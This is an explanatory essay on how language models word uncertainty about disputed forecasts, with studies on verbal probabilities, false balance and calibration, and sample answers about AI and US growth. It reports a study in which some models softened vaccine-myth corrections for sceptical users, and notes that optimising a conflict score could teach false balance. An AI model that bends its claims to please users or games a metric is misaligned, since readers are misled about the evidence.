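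Manski's draft also discusses a climate chapter in a reference manual for US judges. He suggests that its publishers arguably mixed science with advocacy by choosing two authors known as advocates for climate action. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, calls them respected and mainstream and the chapter clear and concise. After 27 Republican state attorneys general objected, the Federal Judicial Center deleted the chapter from its version. Judges who used that version then had neither the mainstream account nor a contrarian one, so the deletion did not make the manual more balanced.

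Admitting uncertainty is also compatible with strong climate policy. In Northwestern University's *Earth Day 2026* (2026), Manski compares such policy to home insurance, which people buy because they can't predict a fire. His preferred method, minimax regret, works without an agreed forecast. It measures how much worse each policy does than the best available one in each scenario, then picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. The example below uses invented figures for the total cost of emission cuts and climate damage.

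| Policy | Cost if damage is low | Cost if damage is high | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3 | 11 | 4 |
| Aggressive | 5 | 7 | 2 |

The aggressive policy is the better choice here because it can turn out at most 2 worse than the alternative, while the moderate policy can turn out 4 worse. Other figures would reverse the result. A reader needs the range of forecasts to make this comparison, because a single number doesn't show the disagreement.

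### How to tell whether experts really disagree

Expertise on one question does not make someone an expert on another. Manski points out that weighing the costs and benefits of policies is outside earth scientists' field, so their 97% agreement about the cause of warming does not support any particular damage forecast. A model that cited it in favour of one would be treating a disputed economic question as if agreement about physics had settled it.

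How an organisation chooses its experts can also decide the result in advance. The Department of Energy picked five contrarians, and the academies picked a committee of sixteen with none. A count of five against sixteen measures only how the organisations chose their authors. *Over 85 environmental scientists claim the US government's new climate report is misleading* reports that the American Meteorological Society made a similar objection, saying such a small and unrepresentative group could not credibly assess the evidence. The economists' panel in Koehler's experiment is better evidence of expert opinion. Its organisers chose members with varied specialities and politics and ask them about a different issue each month, so they can't pick people for their views on any one question.

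How expert opinion is spread matters, as well as how many experts dissent. Skeptical Science's *The new DOE climate report* says that so few scientists hold contrarian views that ten years earlier its author could have guessed a significant number of the five people who wrote the DOE report. In Murphy and colleagues' survey about AI at work, half of the experts gave forecasts between those of the most cautious quarter and the most optimistic quarter. Presenting them as two sides, by quoting one optimist and one pessimist, would leave out that half. A small minority may still turn out to be right, as the few forecasters who expected rapid AI progress did, so a model should treat the count of experts as only one input when it estimates a probability.

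Experts may also agree about the direction of an effect but disagree about its size. If one economist expects warming to cost 1% of output and another expects 10%, both expect a loss. Presenting them as one for and one against would be wrong, but so would reporting only that economists agree on a loss. The Department of Energy's report accepts that the world is warming but argues that the economic damage might be smaller than people commonly believe, which is mainly a dispute about size.

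Some statements that appear to contradict each other are about different things. Manski contrasts the Department of Energy's finding that most extreme weather in the United States has no long-term trend with the academies' finding that hot extremes and very heavy one-day rainfall have increased. But the department's finding is mainly about hurricanes, tornadoes, floods and droughts. He also contrasts the department's claim that scenarios exaggerate future emissions with the academies' statement that estimates of carbon dioxide emissions have low uncertainty. The academies based that statement on fuel records, which cover past emissions. In each pair, both statements could be true, so a model that summarised them as a dispute would overstate how much the reports conflict.

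Another test is whether people would still disagree if they had the same evidence. Someone who predicted a recession in 2022 and someone who reported growth in 2024 may not disagree, because the forecaster had not seen the later figures. Climate models would still give different results from the same data, because they share basic equations for the atmosphere but approximate processes such as cloud formation differently. Disputes about the discount rate would also persist, because they are partly about values. An answer should explain that values are involved, since a reader may otherwise expect the next study to settle the matter.

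### How models respond to sceptical users

Users often reveal their own view when they ask a question, and researchers worry that a model will try to please a sceptical user by giving false balance. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (July 2026), Cheon tested whether this happens in three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Cheon varied how much doubt the user expressed and collected 135,000 single answers about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution.

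None of the models gave false balance on climate change. Llama's score on Cheon's measure of language asserting the scientific consensus nearly tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185, when the user was strongly sceptical. Qwen's score rose by 0.054, with a softer tone, and Mistral's hardly changed. These scores come from counting phrases, but a separate comparison supported the result for Llama. A judge chose its answer to the sceptic as the more assertive of a pair 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

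Llama behaved differently on other subjects and in longer conversations. When sceptical users repeated myths about vaccines, its corrections became slightly weaker. Over five turns of growing scepticism about climate change, it became firmer in correcting myths but less firm in stating basic facts. Its average barely moved, so the average alone would have hidden both changes. The longer conversations used few questions, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

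Cheon also trained simple classifiers to detect the user's scepticism from the models' internal activity. The classifiers were right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral seemed robust because it largely did not represent the scepticism. That is plausible, but 72% is better than chance, and the published error range implies a test of only about 50 examples.

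A user's doubt is not evidence about the climate, so ideally it should not change the probability a model gives a claim. Becoming more assertive in response to doubt did little harm in Cheon's experiment because the consensus was right. With a disputed recession forecast, the same habit would create false consensus by making the model surer of a recession merely because the user doubted it. Cheon did not test forecasts or larger models.

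### Can a score detect hidden disagreement?

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking whether an answer mentions that its sources conflict. The software splits an answer into separate claims and compares each one with every source document. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The software reports the share of claims that are conflicted, and the average share of relevant documents that contradict each claim. For a single claim, the share of contradicting documents is 0.1 if nine documents support it and one contradicts it, and 0.5 if there are five on each side.

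The researchers gave three models sets of documents that disagreed about 100 contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. They asked the models for three-paragraph reports, giving them either no special instructions, a short request to hedge and consider all perspectives, or detailed rules about attribution and conflict.

| Model | Conflicted claims, no special instructions | Short request | Detailed rules |
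|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 53% | 51% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 52% | 56% |

About half of the claims presented only one side of a conflict, and instructions barely reduced that share. This may be partly due to a fault in the measure. For example, if a report reads "Bloomberg's model gave a 100% chance of recession, while Goldman Sachs gave 35%", the software may split the sentence into two claims and count each as one-sided, although the sentence presents the disagreement well. Liu and colleagues suspect this is why the detailed rules, which call for attribution, did no better.

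The score also treats every document as equally reliable. One conspiracy website is enough to make a well-supported claim count as conflicted, and ten reprints of one article count as ten supporting documents. A developer who trained a model only to lower the score could therefore teach it false balance.

Liu and colleagues did find that models' answers can improve when they are told which of their claims conflict with the documents and asked to answer again. On a test of common misconceptions, this raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when the researchers only instructed it to consider the evidence. Among the questions with detected conflicts, it corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed five of 171 right answers to wrong ones. In one failure they describe, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum,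 then changed its answer after identifying several documents that said chewing it was illegal too.

### What the written rules require

In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI asked them to take an objective point of view, describe significant views fairly, and give each view attention in proportion to its support. That would rule out equal space for the 2% of economists who disagreed about the carbon tax. This guidance is less helpful when "support" could mean either the number of experts or the strength of their evidence, because the two can favor different views if most experts rely on the same forecasting model.

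The Model Spec also ranked answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This ranking alone does not determine how to state a 63% chance of recession. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. A confident answer then has a higher expected score than a hedged one whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. If a confident wrong answer is worth −6 points instead, the threshold rises to 83%. Both scales are consistent with the ranking, but at 63% the first favours stating the recession as fact and the second favours a hedge.

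Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which the company uses to train its Claude models, asks Claude to be calibrated in its confidence even when this conflicts with official scientific or government positions. Claude should give balanced information where the evidence is ambiguous or reasonable people's values differ, speak plainly where the evidence is clear, and not use even-handedness to justify false balance. For climate change, this supports a firm answer on the cause and a range for the damage. For a recession, it would let Claude depart from an official forecast with a poor record. But the constitution doesn't explain how to decide whether a forecast is disputed, and a model that had learned the October 2022 headlines as fact might not recognise that there was a dispute.

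In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the language models that US federal agencies buy. Its truth-seeking principle requires models to be truthful and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Economists' forecasts of recession or climate damage fit that description, so a model that stated one as settled would break the rule. However, the order does not define reliable information. If the Department of Energy's report counts as reliable, an agency could argue that a model must treat the human cause of warming as uncertain because five authors whom the government chose dispute it.

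## How should the answer be worded?

Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, models should convey uncertainty, but the rules don't specify the wording. A model can use a probability word ("a recession is likely"), a number ("a 63% chance"), a range ("growth of 1% to 4%") or an attribution ("Goldman Sachs projects"). Experiments with readers support using numbers rather than words, though a number still needs a date, a source and a clearly defined event.

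### How readers interpret probability words

Readers disagree widely about what probability words mean. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how language models express doubt, cites studies in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also read the same word as a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one.

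Official definitions of "likely" differ too. US intelligence agencies define it as 55% to 80%, and the IPCC as more than 66%. The Wall Street Journal's 63% chance of a recession would count as "likely" in an intelligence report but only as "more likely than not" in an IPCC report.

In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested whether readers understand the intelligence agencies' definitions. They showed 924 people, about half of them in Australia, eight statements from US intelligence reports, such as a prediction that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse. Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the authors meant. The researchers compared each participant's range with the official one. If a participant took "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% and the official range was 5% to 20%, the ranges shared 10 of the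 19 percentage points they covered together, an overlap of 53%.

| How the statement appeared | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words, with a link to a table of definitions | 39% | 64% |
| Words, with a definition in a pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| Words, with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people who had a link to the definitions clicked it, so a developer can't solve the problem by defining "likely" on a help page. The number has to be in the sentence, as in "likely (63%)". Even then, many readers didn't fully accept it. When participants saw the official range in brackets, their own ranges overlapped with it by only two-thirds on average.

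Negative words are especially unclear. Participants' best estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely". The average readings of the two words also add up to 85% rather than 100% in the human data that *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) used as a benchmark. "A recession is unlikely" may therefore leave a different impression from "continued growth is likely".

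Word choice can also affect decisions. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of working as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although another group had judged that the two phrases meant the same probability. A model could likewise push two users towards different decisions on the same evidence by telling one that there is "some possibility" of a recession and the other that a recession is "quite uncertain".

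Readers also tend to interpret extreme probability words as less extreme than intended. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, reports that people took "very likely" to mean 84% on average, below the IPCC's 90% minimum for the term. The European Union's food safety agency, EFSA, concludes in its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* that researchers consistently criticise the use of such words alone.

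Some professionals resist numbers because they imply more precision than a judgement deserves. Analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit objected for this reason when a colleague began adding figures such as "1/10" to their reports, but they got used to it over eight years. He found that the figures drew more attention to the analysts' judgements. The objection has some force. A number makes a forecast clearer and easier to check but no more accurate, and *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* points out that people's intuitive probabilities tend to be overconfident.

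If a source states a probability only in words, a model shouldn't invent a number for it. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to convert 11 probability expressions into numbers. The models mostly agreed with people, but they put "possible" at about 51%, compared with 37% in the human data. Even the 37% is misleading, because people split into two groups, one putting "possible" near zero and the other near 50%. A model that turned an economist's "possible" into "a 51% chance" could be attributing a forecast to the economist that the economist never made.

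### How stating uncertainty affects trust

Writers often leave out uncertainty because they fear that readers will stop believing them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether this happens in four online experiments with 4,249 people and one experiment on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

In the first experiment, participants read about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming since 1880. Everyone saw a central estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the four online experiments, the verbal caveat lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, while the range lowered it by 0.15. The verbal caveat also lowered trust in the people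 who produced the number, by 0.21 standard deviations, while the range had almost no effect on that trust.

The verbal caveat may reduce trust more than the range does because readers have to guess how large the error could be. In the unemployment example, the range extends less than 5% on either side of the estimate, but a reader who sees only "somewhat higher or lower" might imagine a much larger error. Participants did perceive the number as more uncertain after the verbal caveat than after the range. Some loss of trust is reasonable, since a reader who learns that a number is uncertain should rely on it less.

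Adding "estimated" or "around" had no such drawback, but it didn't warn readers that the figure was uncertain either. Participants thought the figure was equally certain whether they read that unemployment had fallen by "an estimated 116,000" or just by 116,000.

In October 2019, 1,531 readers of a live BBC article rated its unemployment figure. Some saw 3.9% alone, some saw "an estimated 3.9%", and others also saw the range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers who saw the range thought the figure was less certain than those who saw 3.9% alone, but trusted it about as much. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues later tested ranges for COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). The ranges may have slightly reduced trust in the numbers, but did not affect trust in their source.

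Some people react badly to ranges. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, reports that 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

Readers may also notice a range without noticing how wide it is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, participants' sense of how uncertain the figure was barely changed. An answer that gives a range for economic growth should therefore put it in context, for example by adding that the top of the range is three times the current rate.

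All these experiments were about past or present facts. People already know that the future is uncertain, so a range around a forecast might reduce trust even less. But forecast ranges are often much wider than the ones in the experiments, and readers might find a very wide one useless.

### What attribution can and can't do

Readers who see "Goldman Sachs projects" know whose forecast it is, which helps them check the forecaster's record and interests, but the phrase doesn't show how likely the forecast is to be right or whether other forecasters agree. Even an accurate attribution, such as "Bloomberg's model gives a 100% chance of recession", can mislead on its own.

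The verb matters too. In "the institute found that AI will save £40 billion", the word "found" makes a judgement sound like a discovery, which "estimated" would avoid. Models may not choose such verbs reliably. In *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) gave eight open models short stories and asked them to choose between verbs such as "know", "believe" and "doubt", and the models were better at reporting facts than beliefs.

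In another of their experiments, someone hides a toy in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two boxes, the toy "must" be in the third. If it rules out only one, the toy "may" be in either of the others. Models with 70 to 72 billion parameters chose correctly 80% to 95% of the time, and models with 7 or 8 billion did so 51% to 72% of the time. Every family of models did worse on "may" than on "must". Choosing "must" when "may" is correct is the same mistake as stating a forecast as fact, although these models date from 2024 and the stories didn't involve real forecasts.

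### Do models' words match their confidence?

Even if readers agreed on what "likely" meant, a model would still have to use the word consistently. Researchers have tested this by comparing the model's wording either with how often its answers are right or with its internal confidence. They usually estimate that confidence by asking the same question many times. If nine of ten answers agree, they treat the model as 90% confident.

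In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared how confident models' answers sounded with how accurate they were. They trained a small model to score how confident a sentence sounds, using people's ratings of thousands of hedged sentences. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-5 mini's wording had a calibration error of 0.48, which fell to 0.34 when the researchers asked it to hedge if unsure. The same request lowered a large Qwen3 model's error from 0.30 to 0.19, so the instruction helped but left a large gap between wording and accuracy.

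A model can define a probability word sensibly and still misuse it. The models Petridis and colleagues tested mostly gave such words meanings similar to the ones people gave. But Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, found that these meanings often didn't fit the answers in which models used the words. They took the average human reading of 115 expressions and checked whether more confident wording went with correct answers. It did in seven of eight tests, but in the eighth, on school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's wording predicted correctness worse than chance.

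Models may use hedges consistently, even if they don't use them to mean what people do. If so, a developer could translate the words into numbers. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this idea with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They calculated each model's average internal confidence when it used a given expression, then checked whether that average held for other questions. The typical error was 0.08 to 0.16 for questions from the same set and 0.12 to 0.29 for questions from a different set, which in the worst cases is enough to confuse 50% with 75%.

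The expressions also had similar average confidence levels, so switching from "probably" to "possibly" conveyed little. Most models seemed to rank their expressions consistently across sets of questions, but partly because unhedged sentences reliably ranked highest. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For these models, the presence of a hedge conveyed more than the choice of hedge.

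Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* and found that training models to reason did not by itself bring their wording closer to their internal confidence. Instructions that had helped other models mostly failed with reasoning models. The researchers also measured internal confidence in three ways, and the results differed. On one set of very hard questions, QwQ-32B's average confidence in its reasoning steps was 0.61, 0.70 or 0.82, depending on the method. Without an agreed measure of a model's internal confidence, nobody can be sure how closely its wording matches it.

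Finetuning has worked better than instructions at matching a model's wording to its internal confidence. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) had three open models answer each training question ten times. They added a hedge to each answer based on how many of the others were consistent with it, such as "likely" if 60% were, and trained the models on the hedged answers. On their scale, 1 means wording matches internal confidence perfectly and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. The original models scored 0.52 or 0.53. Asking them to express uncertainty raised this to 0.55–0.59, and the best version of the training raised it to 0.71–0.79. After training, the largest model's share of correct answers fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

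For disputed forecasts, though, this training could make things worse. A model that had read thousands of articles predicting a recession might predict one in all ten of its answers. The training would then teach it to add "it is certain", which would accurately report its internal confidence but be a poor guide to whether a recession was coming. A model answering a question about a disputed forecast should choose words that fit the published probabilities rather than the consistency of its own answers.

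These experiments used questions with known answers, and their newest models are older than the leading models of December 2026. The results are still a good reason to prefer a number from a named source to the model's own hedge.

### The cost of hedging everything

If a model hedged every answer, it would avoid most false certainty, but readers could no longer tell from its wording which forecasts are disputed.

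Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with a 95% chance of being right on each of 80 and a 50% chance on each of the other 20. If it hedges only the 20 doubtful answers, a reader who learns what the hedges mean can give each answer the correct probability, for an average Brier score of 0.088. If it hedges all 100 in the same way, the reader can't tell them apart and can do no better than give each one 86%. The average score then rises to 0.120, about a third worse, even though the answers are just as likely to be right.

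Adding a vague verbal caveat to every answer may have a second drawback. In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, such caveats reduced trust more than numerical ranges did. If a model uses them everywhere, readers may come to distrust its well-supported answers or stop noticing the caveats. Neither effect has been tested directly with disputed forecasts.

Vague hedges also protect the forecaster from being wrong. "AI may affect economic growth" will be true whether growth rises, falls or stays the same, so nobody can use the outcome to improve the next forecast.

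### A source says AI "will" transform US growth

Suppose a user reads an article claiming that AI "will transform US economic growth" and asks a model whether this is true. The best evidence of what experts think is a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and academic economists, which Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) describe in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They forecast average annual growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, first with no assumption about AI and then under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030.

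| Group | Median growth forecast for 2045–2049 | Median if AI progress is rapid | Typical 80% range if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The economists' median forecast for 2025–2029 was also 2.5%, slightly above the recent average of 2.4%. They gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average, with a median of 10%. If the median forecast is right, even rapid progress would not take growth beyond what the United States has seen before, because growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973. But small differences in growth add up, and by 2050 the economy would be 25% larger with rapid progress than in the economists' main forecast.

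An answer must describe these experts accurately. In a summary of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute calls them "69 leading economists", but the researchers had recruited only two of them for being well known. Only 35% were from North America, so "US economists" would be wrong too. Karger and colleagues found that adjusting the results for experience and region made little difference. They contacted 4,866 experts, about 3% of whom completed the survey, and offered prizes for well-explained forecasts rather than accurate ones.

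The range from 1% to 7% also needs careful wording. It runs from the median of the economists' low forecasts to the median of their high ones, so it shows how uncertain a typical economist was but leaves out some of the disagreement between economists. When the researchers combined every economist's full forecast, the top of the range rose to 8.4%.

### Why the economists disagree

Karger and colleagues asked whether economists disagree because they expect AI to improve at different speeds or because they expect different effects from the same AI. For growth in 2025–2029, about 84% of the variance came from economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. Another 16% came from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would happen. This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that the dispute is mainly about AI.

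The calculation counts some disagreement about AI progress as disagreement about its economic effects, because it treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario. But the median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress were only 0.6 points apart. A rough calculation from the spread of the economists' probabilities suggests that this error accounts for less than 2% of the variance, which is too little to change the conclusion. Another problem is that economists who chose the same scenario may still have imagined different AI systems.

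The economists who expected little change pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. They also expected an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips to hold growth back. Participants with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs.

Published estimates of AI's effect differ for similar reasons. Karger and colleagues cite a low estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain. Acemoglu assumed that most of the tasks AI can currently affect are either of low value or too hard to automate reliably. Also in 2024, Aghion and Bunel put the gain at 0.5 to 1.3 points a year. They started from estimates of the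 tasks that GPT-4 could do with additional software, and their result depends on how quickly firms adopt AI and how many of those tasks they can automate profitably. Over ten years, AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% at Acemoglu's rate and about 14% at Aghion and Bunel's highest rate.

A model shouldn't put these figures next to the survey's 2.5% as if they measured the same thing. The survey's figure is for all economic growth, while the published estimates cover only what AI adds to productivity. A model can also easily confuse a yearly gain with a total one. Arnon projected in 2025 that AI would raise US output by 1.5% in total by 2035. Rewriting this as "AI will add 1.5% a year" would imply a gain of about 16% over ten years.

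### Four possible answers

A model could simply repeat the article:

> Yes. AI will transform US economic growth by automating much of today's work and speeding up research.

This wording gives no probability, date or source, and "transform" has no clear meaning. If it means average growth above 3.4% in 2025–2029, the chance is about 25% according to the economists' combined forecast. On that forecast, stating the claim as fact would have an expected Brier score of 0.75, compared with 0.19 for saying 25% (lower is better).

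A model that tries to be fair might give two equal sides:

> Economists are divided. Some believe AI will transform growth, while others believe it will make little difference.

In the survey, half of the economists' central forecasts for 2025–2029 were between 2% and 3%, and most of the uncertainty was within each economist's own forecast rather than between economists. This answer makes expert opinion look more divided than it is, as the paired quotations did in Koehler's experiment.

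A very cautious model might hedge everything:

> It is possible that AI could affect growth to some extent, but this is uncertain and may depend on many factors.

Nothing could prove this answer wrong, and it is consistent with both Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's. It also hedges on whether more capable AI tends to raise productivity, which almost all economists agree it does. It doesn't tell the reader what economists expect or which part of the forecast is in doubt.

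A better answer uses the survey:

> Most economists don't expect it to. In a survey of 69 economists that ended in February 2026, the median forecast was growth of 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, close to the recent average of 2.4%. On average, they gave a 14% chance that AI would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. If it does, their median forecast for the late 2040s is 3.5%, and a typical economist's 80% range runs from 1% to 7%. They disagree much more about how AI would affect the economy than about how fast it will improve. Several years of unusually fast productivity growth would be a good reason to raise these forecasts.

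This wording gives the middle and spread of expert opinion, and states the condition attached to the 3.5% forecast. Without that condition, a reader might take 3.5% to be the economists' main forecast. The economists surveyed also expected total factor productivity to grow by 1.2% a year in 2025–2029, or 2.0% a year if AI progressed rapidly. Several years of growth near 2% would suggest that their main forecast was too low.

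News of better AI models should change the growth forecast less than a reader might expect. The economists' median forecasts for 2025–2029 were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probabilities they gave the three scenarios produces a forecast of about 2.5%. If the chance of rapid progress rose from 14% to 50%, and the other two fell in proportion, the weighted forecast would rise only to about 2.8%. In a later survey, from February 2026, a different panel gave rapid progress a higher chance than the economists had, but its economic forecasts were much the same.

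If the user wants more detail, the model could add Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's, with the assumptions behind each. If asked, it could also give a separate estimate of its own.

### Fitting the forecast into one sentence

A short answer can still be calibrated if it keeps the event, the date and the probability. The reasons and the details of the survey can go first. For example:

> Economists surveyed in 2025–26 typically expected US growth to average about 2.5% a year from 2025 to 2029, with a 10% chance of more than 4%.

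The 10% comes from the economists' high forecasts, which had a median of 4.0%. Anyone can check the outcome in 2030, when the growth figures for 2029 are available. One outcome won't show whether the 10% was right, but a developer could test the calibration of hundreds of such sentences on different subjects. "AI is unlikely to transform growth" is shorter, but no one could score it without first deciding what "unlikely" and "transform" mean.

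When experts give widely different probabilities, the sentence should include the range. For example, the economists' average of 63% in October 2022 came from estimates that ran from 1% to 100%.

Even a headline has room for a probability. The Fox Business headline "US recession odds rise to 100% as inflation squeezes the economy" is 11 words long, and so is "Economists put odds of US recession by October 2023 at 63%".
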